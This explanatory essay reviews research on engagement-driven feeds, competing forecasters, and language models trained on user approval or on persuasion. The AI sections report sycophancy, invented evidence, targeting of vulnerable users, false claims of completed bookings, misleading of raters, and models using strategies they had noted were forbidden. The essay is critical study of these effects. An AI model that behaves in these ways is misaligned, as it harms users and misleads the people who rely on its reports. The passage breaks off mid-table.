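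If users differ in how they could otherwise spend their time, those with better alternatives quit first, so a platform could treat longer sessions among a shrinking audience as a warning sign that p is rising.

The user's foresight limits the damage in this model, but foresight is also the assumption most likely to fail when the stakes are high. People probably learn fairly quickly that a video app wastes their evenings. But v measures what the user gets out of an item by her own judgment, and someone misled about a vaccine by a frightening video may consider the time well spent and so have no reason to quit. The model also leaves out habit, since past sessions do not change how strongly later ones attract the user.

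### Likes that change other people's feeds

In that model, a user who stays too long harms only herself. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio study a feed in which each person's likes affect what everyone else sees.

Users in the model want to know some quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with a hunch about it, and each news item contains an estimate. Hunches and estimates both follow bell curves centred on the true value. Before clicking, a user can see only whether an item is for or against the vaccine and where it ranks in the list. Most users prefer items from their own side, and everyone favours items near the top.

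After reading an item, the user "highlights" it (likes or shares it) only if she is an active user and the item's estimate is within half a standard deviation of her own hunch. People with extreme hunches are more likely to be active. In the simplest version of the formula, nobody exactly at the centre is active, compared with 39% of people one standard deviation away and 86% two standard deviations away.

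The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's score, and a highlight adds a further η. Suppose a balanced item has 100 clicks and 2 highlights, while an extreme one has 40 clicks and 12 highlights. If η is 0, the balanced item leads 100 to 40. If η is 100, the extreme item leads 1,240 to 300. It then moves up the list, where people with moderate views click on it too, and those clicks raise its score further.

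In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. The model's measure of polarisation, the gap between what the two sides read, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, because active users more often found items they were willing to highlight. A platform that profits from engagement would therefore choose a high η. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding out the truth", although nobody in the model lies and the supply of accurate items does not shrink.

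The effect of raising η depends on who highlights items. When Germano and colleagues make all users equally likely to be active, the same increase in η reduces the average distance from the truth from 2.4 to 1.7. Most hunches are close to the truth, so most highlights go to accurate items, and the ranking combines what people know. The researchers suggest that reviews of services work this way, as did much of what people shared about Covid-19 before it became a partisan issue. They also propose taxing platforms for each highlight, which would lead platforms to choose a lower η but would make people less well informed where everyone is equally active.

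The effect of η has opposite signs in these two cases, so it matters how much more active people with extreme views really are. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) measured this with 432 Americans in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Participants saw ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum, clicked on one, and reported whether they would like or share it. Nearly half of those with extreme views said they would, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists. The difference is in the direction Germano and colleagues assume, but much smaller than in their formula. However, the participants' views clustered towards the extremes rather than the centre, which makes the harmful outcome more likely.

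D'Ignazi and colleagues then let 1,534 people use live rankings. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. In the other, a like or share counted as much as 100 extra clicks, and there were separate lists for left-wing, centrist and right-wing users. Left-wing and right-wing users clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side under the second version, mostly at the expense of centrist articles. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly.

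The experiment changed the reward and the personalisation together, so it cannot show the effect of the reward alone. In simulations based on the first group of participants, personalisation had the larger effect. Germano and colleagues find that personalisation increases polarisation but hardly affects accuracy, so some of that 20% may involve no loss of accuracy. The experiment measured clicks on slanted coverage, not false beliefs.

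Both models leave out the like counts that people see on real feeds. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, showed 204 people articles with randomly assigned like counts. The articles with the most likes received 21% of the clicks, and those with the fewest received 7.2%. Position mattered somewhat less. The top article received 17.8% and the bottom one 7.8%. The researchers deliberately exaggerated the gaps between high and low counts, so the results may overstate the effect of likes. Still, visible likes seem to give popular items an advantage beyond their higher rank, which would strengthen the feedback loop.

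For emergencies, the most doubtful assumption is that the truth lies near the line dividing the two sides. If a new virus is far more dangerous than that line suggests, the people who like and share most may include those closest to the truth, and rewarding highlights could spread an accurate warning. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change when the truth is far from the dividing line.

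### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions update gave more weight to shares, comments and reactions and less to passive clicks. In the model, this is an increase in η. Germano and colleagues used opinion surveys to check whether political views then became more extreme, comparing the change among people the update probably affected with the change among people it probably did not.

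Their Italian data come from about 26,600 interviews by the polling company Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. Before the update, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the political centre, centre-left and centre-right. Afterwards, this share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who did not. The two groups had moved in parallel before the update, and the difference became statistically significant in the third month after it. Internet users also became more hostile to rival parties relative to their own. Germano and colleagues describe that increase as 0.9 of a standard deviation, but the figures in their table (an increase of 0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.57) give about 0.12.

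For the United States, they compared Facebook users with users of other social media in six Pew Research Center surveys from 2016 to 2019, with about 11,200 responses. The share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative was 19% before the update. It then rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among the others, depending on the statistical controls. The lowest estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

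The results fit the model but are weak evidence for its mechanism. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, so the study used internet use instead. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, although excluding the months around it makes the estimates slightly larger. The update increased personalisation as well as the weight on highlights. Above all, the surveys recorded how people described their politics, not whether their beliefs were true, so they do not test the prediction about misinformation. Germano and colleagues note that randomised experiments on Facebook during the 2020 American election changed what people saw without significantly changing their political attitudes. They suggest that three months may have been too short, or that changing a small share of users' feeds misses effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes.

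### Forecasters who compete to be noticed

The models so far take the supply of content as given, but an expert can also change her predictions to stand out. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen's *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) shows that when only the best forecaster wins a prize, forecasts end up too far apart. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler's *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) similarly finds that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival's score, and not just score well, should usually exaggerate her probabilities towards 0 or 1.

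A simple case shows how strong this incentive can be. Ten forecasters all believe that the probability of an epidemic is 0.3. If the epidemic comes, the audience will notice only whoever gave it the highest probability, and forecasters who tie will share the attention equally. If it doesn't come, nobody will remember the forecasts.

If all ten say 0.3, each expects 0.3 × 1/10 = 0.03 of the available attention. A forecaster who says 0.31 instead would get all of it if the epidemic comes, so her expected share rises to 0.3. The others then have a reason to say 0.32, and the forecasts keep rising until everybody says 1. A forecaster could also say 1 from the start, since that does at least as well as any other forecast whatever her rivals do. Once all ten say 1, each again expects 0.03.

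Nobody has gained attention, but the forecasts have become much worse. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, was

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

when everyone was honest. It is now 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.70. A health ministry that understands the game cannot correct for the exaggeration either, because the forecasters would also say 1 if they believed the probability was 0.03. Lichtendahl and Winkler are more hopeful about milder forms of competition. As long as forecasts still vary with what the forecasters believe, a decision-maker who knows their incentives can work backwards to the honest probabilities.

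The outcome changes if the audience also rewards correct predictions that nothing will happen. Suppose it notices whoever gave the highest probability to what actually happens. The contest then settles with three forecasters saying 1 and seven saying 0. Each expects a tenth of the attention and would expect less after switching sides. The individual forecasts are poor, with an average Brier score of 0.42, but their average is exactly 0.3. A ministry that averages them therefore gets the right probability, while a television producer who invites only one forecaster hears an unjustifiably certain forecast of 0 or 1.

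Some audiences do remember false alarms. Suppose a correct alarm brings one unit of attention, shared among those who raised it, and a forecaster loses a tenth of a unit for each false alarm. If the ten forecasters can say only 0.3, their honest estimate, or 1, four will still say 1. Each of the four expects to gain 0.3/4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.005 units, while a fifth would expect to lose attention by joining them. The six honest forecasters get no attention, so the audience hears only from the four who exaggerate. Forecasters would have to lose almost 0.4 units per false alarm for all ten to stay honest.

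Competition for a good reputation can instead make forecasters play safe. Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider forecasters who want the market to think them well informed. If the market assumes their forecasts are honest, they do best to shift them towards what everyone already believes. Whether rewarding attention makes a forecaster exaggerate or play safe therefore depends on how her audience treats a mistake that no one else made. With rare disasters, exaggeration may be the greater danger, because one alarm that comes true can make a forecaster's career and most false alarms are soon forgotten.

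### A chatbot that agrees

A chatbot that learns from users' approval may learn to tell each user what they already think. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation between such a chatbot and a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that they are. In the model, they are safe.

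Each round begins with the user voicing an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The bot then looks up two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. In an impartial reply, the bot reports one of the two at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she voiced, even if it has to make it up. She then updates her belief, and the next round begins. The bot's only goal is to agree with her in each round.

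At first, Chandra and colleagues assume that the user believes the bot is impartial. Each reply then multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. She reaches 99% confidence that they are dangerous once she has heard 12 more replies for that view than against it. If the bot really is impartial, the chance of this is below 1% however long they talk, since most of the evidence points the other way.

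Sycophancy reinforces early errors. Suppose half of the replies are sycophantic. When the user is 60% sure of the false view, the next reply has a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% chance of supporting it. Above 60%, the replies tend to make her more confident in the false view, and below 60% they tend to make her less confident. If she starts at 50%, a single misleading reply raises her to 60%.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the false view, and the opinion they happened to voice first determined which users did. Even when one reply in ten was sycophantic, more users became that sure of the false view than with an impartial bot. A bot that invented evidence at random also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every rate, so fabrication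 alone does not explain the result.

One natural remedy is to forbid the bot to say anything false, but it can still choose which true evidence to mention, as this table shows for a bot that is always sycophantic.

| Bot | Chance that a reply supports the false view after she voices that view | Chance after she voices the true view |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic, true statements only | 64% | 16% |
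| Sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 0% |

The 64% is the chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way. Under the truthfulness rule, the tipping point for this bot rises from 50% to about 71%, so the user needs worse luck before the replies start to work against her. In the simulations, the rule reduced the number of users who were badly misled but did not eliminate them, because users still treat a selected fact as if it were a random one. The rule would probably help less outside the model, where a bot has far more than two facts to choose from. With ten pieces of evidence, it could find a true one for the false view 99% of the time.

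Another remedy is to warn the user that the bot may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues also model a user who knows this and tries to estimate how often the bot is sycophantic while judging the evidence. Warned users did better but remained vulnerable. Rijo (2026), in *Always-sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, reports that they remained vulnerable when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. A bot that agrees more often than that is presumably easier to recognize as sycophantic.

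Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which a prosecutor sways a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. With no further evidence, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor designs a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The prosecutor gets these convictions by choosing what evidence the test provides, even though the judge reasons correctly from it.

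If a warned user's initial assumptions about how often bots flatter are correct on average, her beliefs are calibrated, so she is wrong in at most 1% of the cases in which she becomes 99% sure. The dramatic results therefore come from the unwarned user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the bot. Real users probably fall between the two, as they may suspect flattery without discounting it enough. But they can also consult a doctor or a newspaper, while the simulated user's only source is the bot.

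Many people also act on far less than 99% confidence. A parent who would cancel a vaccination at 70% confidence will do so after hearing only three more misleading replies than accurate ones. At that threshold, even a calibrated user can be wrong up to 30% of the times she acts.

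## Training language models to win audiences

Chandra and colleagues assumed that the chatbot in their model flatters its user. Other researchers have tested what behavior a reward produces. They train a language model further to win over an audience or a rater, then compare its answers before and after.

### Simulated shoppers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for customers, votes and likes. In each task, the model reads a source text and writes a short message based on it, either a sales pitch for an Amazon product, a campaign statement for a real candidate, or a social media post about a news article. The model's instructions are to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source. El and Zou used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about 8 billion parameters each and are small by current standards.

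The audience was also a language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages about the same source, wrote down its thoughts and picked the message it preferred. In the first training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, the researchers kept the message that most characters preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In the second, *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict what each character had thought. They trained on 1,024 source texts per task and tested on 1,024 others.

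A trained model would win half of its contests against the original if training had made no difference. Qwen won 57.5% of them on social media after training with text feedback, and Llama won 56.3% in sales after rejection fine-tuning. In elections, the gains were between 2 and 5 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged when it screened them for five kinds of problem.

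| Problem | Qwen: before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Llama: before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
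| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The most striking figure in El and Zou's abstract is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. It comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but these results come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

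"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because GPT-4o checked only whether a message contained a number or statistic that was missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80. A correct figure the model remembered from elsewhere would count as disinformation, but an invented quotation would not. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 20 messages per problem. The labels agreed on 18 of the 20 for four of the problems and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. This check is too small to rule out one false alarm per hundred messages, which would be enough to explain every Qwen pitch that GPT-4o flagged before training.

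The flagged messages explain little of the models' success. Even if each extra post with an invented number had won all of its contests instead of half, Qwen's win rate would have risen by only about 1.6 points, but it rose by 7.5. The audience must mostly have rewarded something else, perhaps a livelier style, so a company that deleted the flagged posts would lose little. This fits poorly with the idea of a bargain, in which models must give up honesty to succeed, unless the models were also misleading people in ways that GPT-4o was not asked to look for.

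To test one result on people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among simulated shoppers. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, which overstates the evidence somewhat, since each person made about two dozen of them. The experiment supports the simulation but does not show that anyone was misled. Training had added only about three flagged pitches per thousand.

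### Audience or fine-tuning?

Two results count against the idea that the models won more often by doing more harm. Llama's social media posts became more popular after training, while their disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half after rejection fine-tuning, although its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

El and Zou repeated everything with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural home. The models again won more often, but the harms were less consistent, rising in 13 of 20 comparisons instead of 18. Populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average. Election disinformation did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Qwen gained 4 to 8 points in sales, far more than with the first audience, while its misrepresentation rose by only 6%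 to 9%.

Fine-tuning itself could be responsible for some of the changes. Further training can weaken habits that a model acquired earlier, such as sticking to its source, regardless of what the new training rewards. El and Zou compare trained models only with untrained ones, so they cannot tell whether a change came from fine-tuning itself or from the audience's preferences. One control would be to train a copy of the model on the same number of its own messages, chosen at random, so that it learns nothing about the audience. If that copy also invented more figures, the audience's preferences would not be the cause. A second copy could be trained on the losing messages. If audiences reward invention, it should invent less than the first. Repeating the training several times would also show how much the results depend on chance during training. The margins of error that El and Zou report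 do not show this, because they come from running GPT-4o's check three times.

An experiment at Meta is better controlled. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety with the same weights, and differed only in the weight on a prediction of whether the user would give the answer a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. The researchers then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

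| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Here the reward clearly caused the changes. Users often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who was still typing. This is a case of causal Goodhart. It also shows approval diverging from engagement, since a model that ends conversations to earn hearts may shorten them.

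The effects are modest in absolute terms. About one message in a thousand received a heart before the 28% increase, and about 1.28 in a thousand did afterwards. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on the choices of expert raters, so a lower score does not necessarily mean less accurate answers. Han and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the limited amount of optimisation available, since using more of it to win hearts leaves less for helpfulness and safety.

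Models also mislead without any training on an audience. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes simulated businesses run by competing language models that had not been prompted or trained to deceive. By the study's main measure, 12.6% of their 2,583 emails were misleading or otherwise misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. The rate did not rise or fall with model capability. The effect of an audience reward therefore has to be judged against the same model's behavior without it, which may already be far from honest.

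### Singling out vulnerable users

A model that talks to one person at a time can learn to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They built four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings:

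- In the therapy conversations, users said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks.
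- In the political conversations, the model learned to agree with users however extreme their views were.

The original model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations, apart from some of the advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users reward good advice, and as few as 2% reward encouragement. The model learned to use the background information about each user to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the vulnerable 2% in their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the same model gave opposite kinds of answer to two users whose descriptions differed almost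 only in the user's character.

Fine-tuning as such cannot easily explain this result. General damage to the model's safety training should have affected all users, but the model misbehaved only with those who had rewarded it for doing so.

The result matters for high-stakes uses because averages hide it. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a better than one-in-three chance of finding none with a vulnerable user. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem, as the model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

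The users were simulated, however, and the researchers decided what they would reward. The researchers described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but report that the model still targeted these users when the descriptions left this out. They concede that the advice conversations were unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step were written to enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward bad advice, but not how many real users do so or how reliably a chatbot could recognise them.

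### Raters who cannot check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly measured whether people made worse judgements, which none of the experiments so far did. The researchers trained models on stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers, which the researchers could check against known solutions.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.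 In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the original model or the trained one.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

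| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised the share that were correct. When the model was trained on ratings of arguments, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. This was not for lack of effort, since evaluators used their full three minutes on reading tasks both before and after training, and on programming tasks they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

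The original reading model also invented evidence, but often clumsily, and it sometimes argued for both answers at once. The trained model invented plausible statistics and argued for only one answer. In programming, training made the code more tangled and harder to check by reading. One faulty program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. The answers improved and misled evaluators far less often. In the reading task, this was partly because the explanations were unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure.

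A later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on how the reading models came to mislead people. (Carroll also co-led the study of vulnerable users.) The researchers inspected the code and found that the training program had cut each passage off after about 480 tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate, what remained did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model that guessed in those cases and answered correctly in all the others would score only about 57%. The reward models never saw the passage at all, so their scores could reflect only how an argument sounded.

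Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave Llama and the reward model the full passages instead of shortened ones, and had Llama reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they used the shortened passages with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortening therefore explains why the model learned so little, but perhaps not all of the original result.

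Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain models on the other two rewards. In programming, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions. This may have encouraged dense programs, but they doubt that it explains most of the effect there. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters often cannot check everything either. The original paper does not mention it.

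The error rates in the table still accurately measure how often people believed those answers. But the reading results now look like evidence about a special case where the model could not find the truth and the reward model could not detect it, so training could only make the answers sound right. When the reward model could check the answer, training for approval made the answers more accurate. The special case is a poor way to train a reading assistant, but it is closer to the position of the adviser forecasting hospital beds, whose audience must rate her months before anyone knows the answer.

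### Changing a juror's mind

Newer experiments reward a model for persuasion itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model acted as prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications fairly easy to identify. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

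With a juror who began at 10%, training increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The 4-billion model used false information in nearly all trials with this juror, and in 73% of trials with a juror who began at 50% and was easier to persuade. The use of false information also carried over to tasks outside the training, in which the models sold houses and gave nutrition advice.

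The figures from Wei and colleagues suggest that the juror's judgement became almost useless, though they did not measure whether the verdicts were right. A shift of 0.86 from a starting point of 0.1 means an average probability of guilt of 96% across 100 different cases. A juror that sure of nearly every defendant's guilt is hardly distinguishing strong cases from weak ones. Unlike a human juror, this one did not hear the defence.

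The strategies most closely associated with large shifts in the juror's belief included misrepresentation, false information and pressure to change that belief, but also some legitimate ones, such as appeals to logic. The reward did not depend on whether a strategy was legitimate. Not all the invented claims were deliberate lies. When the researchers asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, the models became worse at recognising them as inventions as training went on, even though they were becoming more obvious.

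Human audiences show a similar pattern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Further training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate. This trade-off may be weaker in a chatbot trained for general approval, because the people in this experiment risked little by changing their minds and some of the models had been trained specifically to persuade.

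### Safety training, filters and penalties

Developers who reward approval can also train against the side effects, with mixed success so far. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

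The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the model's training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. That behaviour is harder to catch because discouraging a booking is sometimes good advice.

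Telling a model the rules did not work well either. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor definitions of legitimate and illegitimate strategies, and trained some versions on examples of honest persuasion. These measures helped at first, but the models soon went back to illegitimate strategies once the reward for persuasion outweighed them. In some cases, a model wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden, then used it anyway. Training models to recognise invented claims made them nearly perfect at it, but hardly changed how many illegitimate strategies they used.

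Changing the reward worked better. When Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of illegitimate strategy, the use of such strategies fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. The juror's belief shift still grew, but only by about a quarter. Starting from examples of honest persuasion written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved both results. However, the same Qwen model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the violations, so the prosecutor may partly have learned which violations that model fails to detect. False claims were also harder to reduce than coercion.

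Developers can pursue engagement without rewarding a model directly for how users behave. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people talk to for entertainment and company. The developers wanted more engagement but found user signals too noisy to be the main reward. They relied mostly on trained annotators to compare replies, and used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up mainly to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions tested on the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Over the project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

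So engagement can rise together with another quality that developers measure and train for. But annotators can easily judge whether a model stays in character, and these results don't show whether the characters' statements were true. Wei and colleagues' penalty likewise depended on a list of evidence that a judge could check each claim against. Someone training a model to advise on an epidemic would have no such list for its forecasts, so they would have to penalise false confidence before knowing which forecasts were wrong.

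## Laboratory experiments on people judging for an audience

Training a language model on approval changes the model itself. A person who wants to please an audience can instead keep her opinion and say something else, though she may also come to believe what she says. To find out which happens, researchers can randomly assign people a reward that depends on an audience, or a feed shaped by other people's votes, and then ask them for judgements that have a right answer.

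### Guessing what your party will like

Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants saw 16 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts, eight true and eight false, and judged whether each was accurate. Half suited Democrats and half suited Republicans. One false headline claimed that the White House chef had quit because Donald Trump had eaten nothing but fast food for six months.

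The second experiment, with 998 people, tested an audience reward. One group could earn up to a dollar for judging accuracy correctly. Another could earn up to a dollar for identifying the headlines that, if shared by the participant, would be liked by members of the participant's own party. A third group could earn both bonuses, and a control group could earn neither. The table shows each group's truth discernment score. Adding 8 to the score gives the number of correct answers out of 16.

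| | No bonus for accuracy | Bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus for guessing likes | 2.02 | 3.01 |
| Bonus for guessing likes | 1.78 | 2.42 |

The audience bonus lowered discernment by 0.24 among people with no accuracy bonus and by 0.59 among people who had one. With only about 250 people in each group, the first drop could easily be due to chance. The *main effect* of the audience bonus, which compares everyone who could earn it with everyone who could not, is the average of the two drops, about 0.42. This estimate is more precise because it uses the whole sample, and it is statistically significant (P = 0.006). The two drops do not differ significantly, so the bonus may lower discernment by about the same amount whether or not people also have an accuracy bonus.

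The abstract's statement that the audience incentive decreased accuracy is therefore right about the pooled comparison, but the group with only the audience bonus did not differ significantly from the control group. (The paper gives P = 0.241 for that comparison and P = 0.676 for the group with both bonuses against the control group. These look swapped, since the second gap is the larger one, but neither is significant either way.)

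The audience bonus in this experiment depended on a separate question, so nobody could earn anything by calling a false headline true, and any loss of accuracy was a side effect. The money may not have caused it, though. People with the audience bonus had to think about their party's tastes just before they judged each headline, and that extra question could have distracted them. A group that answered the question without pay would have shown whether the money or the question was responsible.

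The audience bonus made people's beliefs slightly less accurate, but it had no significant effect on how much more readily they believed headlines that suited their own side. It did shift what they were willing to share toward the audience's side. On a six-point scale, willingness to share headlines that suited their own side, true or false, rose from 1.80 in the control group to 1.98 with the bonus.

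Paying for accuracy had a larger effect, about one more correct answer in 16. Most of the gain came from true headlines that suited the other party, which 38% of people in the control group believed, compared with 56% of those paid for accuracy. Across all four experiments, the payment increased belief in every true headline and did not significantly reduce belief in any false one. It seems to have made people more willing to accept facts that suited the other party, but no better at spotting false headlines.

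### When answering to others helps

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied what happens when people expect to justify themselves to somebody whose views they don't know. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes an experiment in which 325 people gave their views on four controversies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered in confidence. Others expected to defend their answers in a recorded conversation with another participant. The researchers told some of this second group that the other person was liberal, told some that the person was conservative, and gave the rest no description. Half of all the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the other half did so afterwards.

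The researchers scored the written thoughts for *integrative complexity*, which measures how many sides of an issue a person sees and how well the person connects those sides. On a scale from 1 to 7, a statement that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. A response from someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | How liberal the position was (1–7), thoughts first |
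|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
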